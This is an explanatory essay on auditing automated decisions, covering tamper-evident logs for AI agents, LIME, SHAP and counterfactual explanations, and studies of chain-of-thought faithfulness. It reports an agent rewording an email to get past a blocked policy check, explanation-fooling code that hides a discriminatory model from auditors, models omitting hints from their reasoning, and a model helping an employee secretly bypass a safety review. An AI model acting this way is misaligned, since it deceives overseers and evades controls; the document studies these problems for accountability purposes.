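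The manufacturer had reasons to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that care management programmes exist partly to save money, and other developers, including non-profit hospitals, chose the same target. If the policy had been to find expensive patients, the algorithm would have carried it out properly. A reviewer can call the target a mistake only by comparing it with a separately stated policy. The researchers could make that comparison because they had information that outsiders rarely get in full: the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and the patients' later outcomes.

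### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A good rule doesn't protect people if the organisation changes it for those it dislikes. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary of work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, defines procedural regularity as deciding "under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". The full article (Kroll et al., 2017) breaks this down into four properties: the same rule produced every decision, the organisation recorded the rule before it knew whom it would affect, anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the result, and no interested party controlled any random choices. The article traces the idea to the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires general rules rather than rules made for a particular person. A corrupt tax authority, for example, could choose whom to audit, guess what their returns would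 contain and write a rule that caught them.

Publishing the rule is the obvious safeguard, but tax cheats could then avoid whatever the authority looks for, and a lender would lose a trade secret. Nor does published code prove that the organisation used that code for a given decision. Kroll and colleagues get around both problems with two tools from cryptography, and for a lender the procedure would go like this:

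1. Before taking applications, the lender computes a "commitment" to its rule and publishes it. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from the commitment, and the lender cannot later pass off a different rule as the one inside.
2. For each applicant, the lender also publishes commitments to the inputs and to the decision. There are now three envelopes: *A* for the rule, *B* for the inputs and *C* for the outcome.
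3. The lender adds a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement is that applying the rule in *A* to the inputs in *B* gives the outcome in *C*.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and confirm that *A* was the same for every applicant.
5. If an applicant challenges her refusal, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes and can verify that the contents match what it published.

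A lender might refuse to open an envelope or claim to have lost the key. The court would not learn what was inside, but it would know that the lender had misbehaved and could assume the worst about the contents.

Kroll and colleagues use the lottery for American immigrant visas to show why random decisions need an extra step. Some applicants suspect the State Department of favouritism, and the department initially announced wrong results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. The software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. Kroll and colleagues propose calculating every random number from a single starting value, which the department would create by combining sources that no one party controls. Officials could still add fake entries and hand a winning place to a friend, which they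 concede is difficult to rule out.

These proofs do not establish that the rule is lawful or wise, or that the inputs are true. The health algorithm applied one formula to everyone and could have passed every check. If an applicant's file contains a stranger's late payments, the lender will have committed to an inaccurate file and shown that it processed that file correctly. The technique can prove somewhat more when someone can state the desired property precisely. A lender could prove that an applicant's score would have been the same with her gender reversed. But someone has to think of the property first, and few people would have thought to test the health algorithm's use of costs as its target.

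The computing needed for such proofs has been another obstacle. Early work on applying them to machine learning, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had not yet got beyond logistic regression, a simple kind of model that many credit scores resemble. AI agents are a worse fit, however little computing a proof takes, because a decision is reproducible only if the record contains everything that influenced it. An agent that shops online reacts to web pages that may be different an hour later.

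### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer reconstructing one decision can start from the following records. Records for a scoring model would normally not include tool calls, which are requests that an AI agent sends to other software.

| Record | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood at the time | Whether the facts were right, even if someone has since corrected the file |
| Model version | Whether this was the model the organisation had tested and approved |
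| Threshold and policy version | Whether the score led to the right outcome under the rules then in force |
| Instructions | What the user asked for and what the provider's standing instructions added |
| Tool calls, with their contents and results | What the AI agent did and what information it had at that point |
| Human interventions | Who approved, changed or overrode a step |

A record can include an event but omit the details an auditor needs to assess it. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows that an AI agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer. In another of their examples, the log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email and that the agent then changed the wording, tried again and got a person's approval. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email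 from an attempt to get round the policy.

The separate records also have to be linked. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that each action record link the original request, the permissions, the relevant policy, the tool call and the data it touched. In the case of the unwanted shirt, such a record would have connected the charge to the instruction not to buy. When several AI agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping their records coherent. That is sensible within one company, but it is less clear who would do it when a shopper's agent deals with a retailer's.

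A perfect log of one decision would not have exposed the problem with the health algorithm. A reviewer would have found the right claims data, the approved model and a correctly calculated score, because the mistake was made earlier, when somebody chose what the model would predict. This is the best argument for reviewability, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) describe it in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, in which judges examine how a public body reached its decision, including what it took into account. They divide automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating them afterwards) and want records of what people and software did at each. The commissioning records for the health algorithm would ideally have included the reason for predicting costs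 and any alternatives the developers considered.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep records that are relevant to the people who will review them, accurate, comprehensible and proportionate to what is at stake, rather than to record everything. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when an organisation cannot explain a decision because nobody thought to keep the information. This carelessness gets less attention than deliberate concealment, but it is probably at least as common, and it is much easier to fix.

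### Reasons that the AI agent writes down itself

Tool calls show what an AI agent did but not why. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), by Vispute and Kadam of Oracle, proposes a format for recording the reasons. For every step, their Agent Execution Record has fields for what the agent intended, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its strategy. The record also includes each version of the plan, the final verdict with a confidence score, the explanations the agent rejected, and the chain of people and systems that gave the agent authority.

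Vispute and Kadam work through the example of an AI agent investigating a database failure. The agent checks that the network names work, finds that one of three machines is not accepting connections, revises its plan and traces the fault to a lack of memory. They argue that nobody could reliably work out the agent's reasons later from its actions alone. One agent might check a component because it is going down a list and another because it recognised an error code, but both would leave identical tool calls.

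They also warn that the agent fills in the reasoning fields itself. It may invent a coherent story afterwards or write something plausible but empty, and agents built on different models describe themselves in different styles. Vispute and Kadam reply that doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported, and people find them useful. The comparison is imperfect, since a forum can question a doctor under oath and punish her for a false note. The format also puts the intention in the same entry as the result, and it doesn't appear to require the agent to record its intention before seeing the result. Saving the intention first would be an easy improvement.

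Their main safeguard is an execution log that the agent cannot alter. Separate programs intercept the agent's tool requests, system commands and file changes. Another program then compares this log with the agent's own record and scores how well they match from 0 to 1. In one case, the agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. The comparison can catch that kind of error, but it cannot confirm why the agent acted as it did.

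A reviewer can sometimes test a reason against the logged results. In the database example, the agent rules out a network fault, saying that all the machines were reachable, and cites its first step as evidence. But that step only looked up the machines' addresses, without contacting them. The conclusion may have been right, but the evidence for it was missing, and a reader can discover this only because the record shows the tool's output next to the agent's interpretation. Vispute and Kadam have not yet done most of their planned evaluation, so it is not yet known how often reviewers would catch such gaps in practice.

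Whoever keeps the log may have a reason to change it. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary files and that intruders often rewrite them. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only accepts additions, a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. With fingerprints, changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. But a company that controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so it helps to give someone else a copy of the latest fingerprint. None of these levels ensures that an entry was accurate when it was written. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a delay no shopper would notice.

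### What records cost

Storage is the least convincing objection to keeping records. Vispute and Kadam estimate that the record of a ten-step investigation takes up 25 to 130 kilobytes in their format, compared with about 560 for a common method that repeatedly saves the agent's whole state. These are rough figures for a stylised case, but even at the upper end, a million investigations would need only 130 gigabytes. How long an organisation keeps the records matters more. By default, Vispute and Kadam's software deletes records after 14 days and keeps only 50 of them, unless someone marks them for preservation. That may suit engineers fixing databases, but the record would be gone by the time a customer noticed a strange charge on next month's statement.

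Keeping logs poses a serious risk to privacy, and the risk grows the longer they are kept. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain the user's whole task, personal data the agent came across and the credentials it used, which makes the log worth stealing. The paper suggests encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who may read the log and for what purpose. Cobbe and colleagues add that detailed records of a decision process can also be used to monitor the staff who take part in it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving different people different views of the record. Developers could see detailed errors, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the provider responsible and the available remedy. This is a reasonable compromise, provided that a reviewer can see more of the record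 when the affected person disputes what she is shown.

An organisation may need to restrict who sees a record to protect trade secrets, but that is a poor reason not to keep the record. A lender can store its model and threshold privately, publish only cryptographic commitments to them, and disclose the originals to a court under confidentiality rules.

A company whose AI agents make thousands of purchases a day cannot have people read every log, and an applicant who was sent hundreds of pages of records would learn little from them. Checkable rules reduce the reading, because a program can search any number of logs for purchases made without prior approval and pass on only those. A program can't detect a badly chosen target in this way, so someone has to read the commissioning file and judge whether the number the model predicts is what the organisation set out to find.

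## Explaining the decision of a scoring model

A complete record of a refusal contains the applicant's data, the model version and the threshold, but not which of her circumstances led to the refusal. With most scoring models, someone has to work that out afterwards using a separate method. Three methods dominate the research, and a reader can check all three by hand on a small invented example.

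A lender scores applicants with this formula:

*S* = 10 × income − 40 × debt ratio + 0.5 × months in job

Income is in thousands a month, and the debt ratio is the share of income spent on repaying debts. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 20. One applicant earns 3,000 a month, spends half of it on debts and, according to the lender's file, has been in her job for 12 months. She scores 30 − 20 + 6 = 16, so the lender refuses her. This formula is short enough to understand without a special explanation method, which makes it a good test of such methods, because anything odd in an explanation must come from the method.

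### A simple copy of the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds a "local surrogate", a simple model that imitates the lender's model for people similar to one applicant. LIME needs no access to the model's inner workings. It only has to submit data and see the resulting scores:

1. The software makes up several thousand variants of the applicant by changing her data at random. One variant might have an income of 3.2, a debt ratio of 0.45 and 20 months in the job.
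2. It runs the lender's model on every variant. This one scores 24.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the real applicant.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, usually with a limit on the number of inputs, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

In slightly simplified notation, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

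Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the lender's model, π(*z*) is the weight of variant *z*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

The lender's formula is already linear, so LIME recovers its coefficients exactly, with 10 for income, −40 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for months in the job. These shouldn't be ranked as they stand, because a whole unit of debt ratio is an enormous change and a month is a small one. One solution is to state the effect of a typical difference between applicants (a standard deviation), as Patel does in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). If the standard deviations are 1 for income, 0.15 for the debt ratio and 40 for months, the coefficients become 10, −6 and 20, and time in the job matters most. These coefficients show how the score responds to changes, but they are the same for every applicant, including those the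 lender approves, so they don't explain what lowered this applicant's score.

If the model is not linear, the result also depends on how widely the variants range. Suppose months beyond the first 24 earned no points. Variants with 6 to 18 months would give a coefficient of 0.5 per month, while a much wider range would give a smaller one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is far from linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear copy. They suggest measuring how well the copy fits the variants and reporting this to the user. This check is worth doing, but Patel found that the fit can stay almost constant while the coefficients change.

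### Dividing up the difference

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which compares an applicant's score with a reference score, such as the average applicant's, and divides the difference among the inputs. SHAP treats the inputs as players in a game and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds.

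To see how it works, start with the reference applicant's data and switch to the real applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each switch. The order of switching can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The attribution for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *F* is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the score once the inputs in *S* have switched. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when nothing has switched yet, 1/6 for each case in which one other input has, and 1/3 when both have.

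In a linear formula, switching an input has the same effect at every stage, so its attribution is its coefficient times its difference from the reference. The reference here is the average applicant, who has an income of 3.5, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 48 months in the job, and scores 47. The refused applicant's attributions are −5 for income, −8 for the debt ratio and −18 for time in the job. They add up to −31, the difference between the refused applicant's score of 16 and the average applicant's 47.

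Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also deducted 10 points from anyone with a debt ratio above 0.4 and less than 24 months in the job. The deduction would appear only after both inputs had switched, so whichever switched second would be assigned all of it. Each input switches second in half of the orders, so SHAP assigns each another −5. This equal split is a sensible convention, but the lender's rule doesn't divide the deduction between the two inputs.

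Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the score has three attractive properties. The attributions add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof doesn't settle which reference to use, and the choice can change the main reason for a refusal:

| Reference | Its score | Income | Debt ratio | Months in job |
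|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (3.5, 0.3, 48) | 47 | −5 | −8 | −18 |
| Average of approved applicants who recently changed jobs (4.5, 0.3, 20) | 43 | −15 | −8 | −4 |
| Zero on every input | 0 | +30 | −20 | +6 |

Time in the job is the main reason in the first row and income in the second. In the third, only the debt ratio counted against her. All three rows are correct, so the lender could truthfully name any of the three as the main reason. The second row may be the most useful if she wants to know why the lender approved people at a similar point in their careers. A lender should at least disclose the reference group and choose it before anyone asks for an explanation, for the same reason it should set its threshold in advance.

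Real models seldom accept missing inputs, so SHAP software fills them in with data from a sample of other people. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years. Patel cites work by Aas and colleagues showing that Shapley values are inaccurate when the software treats related inputs as independent.

### The smallest change that would have worked

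A counterfactual explanation leaves the score undivided and states a change that would have led to approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find one by searching for the alternative input *x′* that minimises

λ[*f*(*x′*) − *y′*]² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises missing the desired output *y′*, and the second penalises distance from the applicant's actual data *x*. The software raises λ until the result is close enough to the target. The refused applicant needs four more points, which she could get with 0.4 more income, a debt ratio 0.1 lower or 8 more months in the job.

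The smallest of these changes depends on how the software measures distance. If it adds up the squared raw differences, the smallest change combines all three inputs in a way no applicant could use: a debt ratio about 0.094 lower, about 24 more in monthly income and less than an hour more in the job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ on it, and adding the results without squaring them. If the deviations are 0.7 for income, 0.1 for the debt ratio and 24 for months, the distances are 0.57, 1 and 0.33, so the software would report the 8 extra months in the job. Leaving out the squaring also favours answers that change only one or two inputs.

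A poor distance measure can give unusable results, as Wachter and colleagues' own demonstration shows. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. When they used raw squared distances, the search suggested raising one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. After they adjusted for the spread of each input, the suggested average was 2.9, with most of the improvement coming from the exam. The search also changed Black students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

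Even a small change may be bad advice, because changing one input can change another. Huang and Grote credit Karimi and colleagues with this objection. In the example, the applicant might find a job that pays 3,400 a month, the income she was told she needed. But her months in the job would go back to zero, and her score would fall to 34 − 20 + 0 = 14. To reach 20 by changing jobs, she would need to earn 4,000 a month.

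### When the file is wrong

Suppose the applicant has really been in her job for 120 months, but somebody entered 12. Her true score is 30 − 20 + 60 = 70, far above the threshold.

LIME gives the same coefficients as before, because the lender's formula awards half a point per month whether the file contains 12 months or 120. SHAP with the average applicant as the reference attributes −18 to time in the job, whereas the correct data would give +36. If the lender tells her that her time in the job counted against her, she may become suspicious, or she may conclude that this lender expects more than ten years. With the recent job changers as the reference, time in the job contributes least and might not appear in a short list of reasons.

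Counterfactuals about income or debt would not help her either. If told she needed 8 more months, she could think that the lender requires 128. "You would have been approved with 20 months in your job" would reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, where a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of an incorrect debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual exposes the error only if it happens to concern the incorrect entry and gives a figure the applicant can compare with her own.

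A more faithful method would not solve this problem, because the model did use 12 months and all three methods correctly describe what it did with that number. None of them can check the number against the applicant's employment contract. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants the recorded data and asking whether it is right. In this case, a line reading "months in job: 12" would be more useful than any of the explanations.

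Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants run the model on corrected data. If an applicant can prove that a figure was wrong, and the lender's model approves her with the correct one, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on for everyone else.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even when the file is right, the common methods cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. They consider an applicant who compares an explanation with a reasonable belief about lending, such as that a higher income should improve her chances. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient, the model seems to have made a mistake. They prove that if her belief is correct and LIME's copy of the model fits well enough, the model must be wrong about somebody similar to her, though it can still be right about her.

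Suppose a loan applicant earns 3,000. Among people otherwise like her, those with incomes of 2,900, 3,000 and 3,100 repay with probabilities of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, but the lender's model estimates 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80. The model's estimates fall as income rises, when they should increase. Its estimate for the applicant is still exactly right, and a lender that requires a probability of 0.90 would be correct by its own standard to refuse her.

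A counterfactual has the same weakness. The scoring formula rejects an applicant with her income and debt ratio who has been in the job for 19 months, and accepts one who has been there for 20. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the lender got one of them wrong, but the mistake may have been approving the second. Freiesleben and colleagues extend the argument to Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the decision almost never changes for similar people. Nearly every model makes some errors, so evidence of an error in a similar case is a reason to look more closely at a refusal, but a poor reason to overturn it.

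They propose other evidence, including the predictions of equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which random numbers to start with, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. If the lender has no reason to prefer the model it happened to use, there is at least a 30% chance that this model was wrong. That estimate assumes correct data and requires the lender to train many models. But it bears directly on whether she was wrongly refused, which SHAP and LIME results do not.

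### Different explanations of one decision

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against refusal. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

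LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are exact. In the loan example, LIME's coefficients rank time in the job first, income second and the debt ratio last, while SHAP, with the average applicant as the reference, ranks the debt ratio second and income last. Income also has opposite signs, with a coefficient of +10 in LIME because more income raises the score, and a value of −5 in SHAP because this applicant earns less than average. A loan officer who did not know what each number measured could easily tell the applicant the opposite of the truth.

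In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) found similar disagreement with a realistic credit model, which combined five models trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME had eight of their ten most important inputs in common but agreed only loosely on the order. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, and a result like this could have arisen by chance. Pratama and Tseng average the two methods, hoping to cancel out the quirks of each, but this seems unlikely to work when the methods measure different things.

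Pratama and Tseng also report that income's attribution was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the rest, which they treat as instability. But a sensible model would also produce an even split if about half the applicants earned less than the reference. In the invented formula, income always helps, yet its attribution is negative for everyone who earns less than the reference and positive for everyone who earns more. The finding does show that nobody should guess the direction of an attribution from the name of the input. In one case, a language model that Pratama and Tseng used to put the results into prose reversed the direction of three factors.

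*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that explanations can also disagree by chance, because LIME samples at random and a second run can explain the same decision differently. Patel has now measured this effect alongside that of a routine choice in preparing data. The model was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, trained on American census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before it reached the model, and compared the explanations for 120 people with the original ones.

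SHAP's attribution for age changed by a large amount for 45% to 94% of the 120, depending on the bands, even though the model's answer stayed the same. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between repeated SHAP runs. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, and in four of the six set-ups its average change was no greater than its random variation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME in a test on synthetic data.

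These figures sound worse than they are, because banding changed the age given to the model, by about six years on average with the widest bands, and SHAP's attribution should have changed somewhat as a result. The order of importance hardly changed, and the three most important inputs typically stayed the same. An applicant who received a short list of reasons would probably have received the same list with or without banding, but the exact number of points beside each reason is much less reliable.

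### Explanations that hide the reason

LIME and SHAP submit invented applicants to the model, many of whom look unlike any real applicant, and a dishonest lender can exploit this. In the best-known trick, which Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020, the lender adds code that recognises the invented applicants and scores them with a harmless model, but uses a discriminatory model for real applicants. The resulting explanation accurately describes the harmless model instead of the one used to make real decisions.

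People can also manipulate a model's explanation by changing how they prepare the data. Patel describes experiments in which Hwang and colleagues kept a trained model fixed and changed only how its inputs were represented. This substantially changed SHAP's results, and they noted that someone could use the technique to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

A lender can also mislead applicants without any special code. Suppose it wants to avoid questions about time in the job, because that input penalises people who have recently returned from caring for children. It could choose the recent job changers as its SHAP reference group, or offer the counterfactual about income. Both explanations would be true. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, and would let applicants test changes of their own choosing. That is a better safeguard than asking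 the lender to choose fairly, although an applicant still has to think of the right change to test.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from a survey of more than 300 publications that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. They argue that certifying this requires knowing what would happen if a person's group changed, which observed data cannot establish without assumptions about cause and effect. This is a persuasive warning to auditors, but an explanation can still uncover discrimination, as one did in the law school example, even if finding none proves little.

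These experiments show that deception is possible but do not measure how often companies practise it. An auditor with access to the whole program is much more likely to find it than one who can only submit queries. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues propose would not expose the deception by themselves, because a lender could commit to a program that contained both models.

### Models that people can read

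A lender could avoid the trouble with separate explanations by using a model that does not need one. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Such models include short scoring formulas, small decision trees and lists of if-then rules. With the invented formula, the lender could send the refused applicant her whole calculation, 30 − 20 + 6 = 16, and the data behind it. She could check the arithmetic, spot the wrong number of months and ask why a month is worth half a point.

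In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using such models in high-stakes decisions. Leonelli restates it in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), arguing that separate explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and that an applicant who disputes one is disputing an approximation of the model. Leonelli overstates the point in claiming that these explanations have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning, since exact Shapley values always add up to the model's output. But the practical objection holds, because a lender can dismiss a complaint about a LIME coefficient by blaming LIME, and it would have no such excuse if the complaint were about its own formula.

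The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better. Accuracy matters to applicants as well as lenders, because a less accurate model turns away more people who would have repaid or approves more who will default. In credit scoring, the advantage of complex models is real but varies. Pratama and Tseng describe the margin that earlier studies found for tree-based models over logistic regression, a standard simple model, as "material but not overwhelming". Their own combination of five models had a 95.4% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, 1.4 percentage points more than the best single model.

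The gain nearly disappeared once scores were turned into decisions. Of the 1,422 defaults in the test data, the combined model missed six fewer than a well-tuned random forest, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. Better rankings can therefore have little effect on who gets a loan. The comparison does not show that a simple formula would have done as well, because a random forest is also too complicated to read. A lender that wants to use an opaque model should therefore train a readable one on the same data, compare their decisions and keep the result with its commissioning records. A difference as small as six defaults in 1,422 would be a weak reason to use a model that nobody can read.

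Readable models also have limits. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear formula with hundreds of inputs. Even the short formula does not determine which of the applicant's circumstances was the main reason, as the three SHAP references showed. A readable formula alone would not have corrected the choice of target for the health algorithm either.

Separate explanations also remain useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The developers could see from a few explanations that the test result did not show how well the program would classify other messages. Approximate explanations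 were good enough for this because the developers could check what they suggested against the data.

Leonelli thinks Rudin's advice is harder to follow when a system has to read free text, since a decision tree cannot replace a language model. He proposes using the language model to extract facts from a benefits application, such as the claimant's employment status, income, residency and contribution record. A Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts have approved, would then assess eligibility. A claimant could challenge a particular link in the diagram. The proposal is still a design, and Leonelli considers the translation of text into the network's categories its least certain part. A mistake there would put a false entry into the file, like the missing zero, and the network would calculate correctly from false information.

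## Explaining what a language model or AI agent did

Unlike a scoring formula, a language model can answer when someone asks why it rejected a benefits claim or made a purchase. It produces the answer in the same way as any other text, by predicting one small piece at a time from what is already in the conversation. This process doesn't guarantee that the answer, though it resembles testimony, describes what caused the earlier output. A person might also lie or misremember, but she usually has some memory of making the decision.

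*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a small case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described adding the digits and carrying, the method children learn at school. Because the answer was right and the described method works, a forum that checked only whether the explanation made sense would have accepted it.

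### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 might work out that the third side is 13, then add the three sides to get 30. Because these steps come first, they can influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But they may not be what produced it. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it includes every important cause. If the prompt falsely states that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies the 32 but presents it as its own addition, the chain of thought is unfaithful because it omits the prompt's influence on the answer.

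Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, treat the hint as the cause.
4. Have another language model read the chain of thought and judge whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

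Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using five kinds of written hint. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint: it was 35.5% when the hint was a supposed earlier answer of the model's own and 79.4% when it was an answer key obtained through unauthorised access.

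These rates are much higher than the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but with more explicit hints and a more generous standard for what counted as acknowledgement. A second scoring method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's from 68.3% to 98.9%. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and scoring method produced it. The test can also understate faithfulness, because a model may switch answers for an unrelated reason and land on the hinted option by chance, in which case it has nothing to acknowledge.

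Young also counted hint-related words in the reasoning and in the final answer. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as models suppressing what they recognise, which is a strong claim to base on a keyword count, since a short answer leaves out most things. But users often see only the answer, and an organisation that stores nothing else discards the text most likely to mention what influenced that answer.

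AI agents make the problem harder because much of what influences them comes from emails, web pages and files that the user did not type in. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or as a tool result. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leanings. When an answer matched the user's leanings, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it.

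All 15 models acknowledged the user's preferences less often when they learned of them through a tool than from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer them. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. A related gap concerned how often models adopted a preference without saying so. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In several of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's own message. Some answers may have matched the user's preferences for other reasons, so the rates do not prove concealment in any single case. They do suggest that a chain of thought is least informative about the material an agent collects for itself, which its principal is also least likely to have seen.

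### Changing the prompt and running it again

A planted hint can show that models leave out causes, but a principal with an unexpected result does not know the cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, developed a way to look for it, which they call CHIVE:

1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
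2. Have a second model pick out unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. Have an investigating agent edit the prompt, collect 30 new responses and count how often the behaviour still occurs. It typically runs 5 to 15 such experiments.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma got the range wrong in 1 of 30.

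Other experiments tested rival explanations. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function alone, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did reduced the error rate only to 73%, while renaming them "upper" and "lower" reduced it to 57%. These results make a good case that the parameter names caused the mistake. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

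The same method can show that a chain of thought gives the wrong reason. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An employer that uses a language model to shortlist job applicants could run the same check by shuffling the applications.

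An experiment can also identify who should answer for a model's behavior. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review. Investigators traced this to a line in the model's standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold", and whoever wrote that line can explain and defend it.

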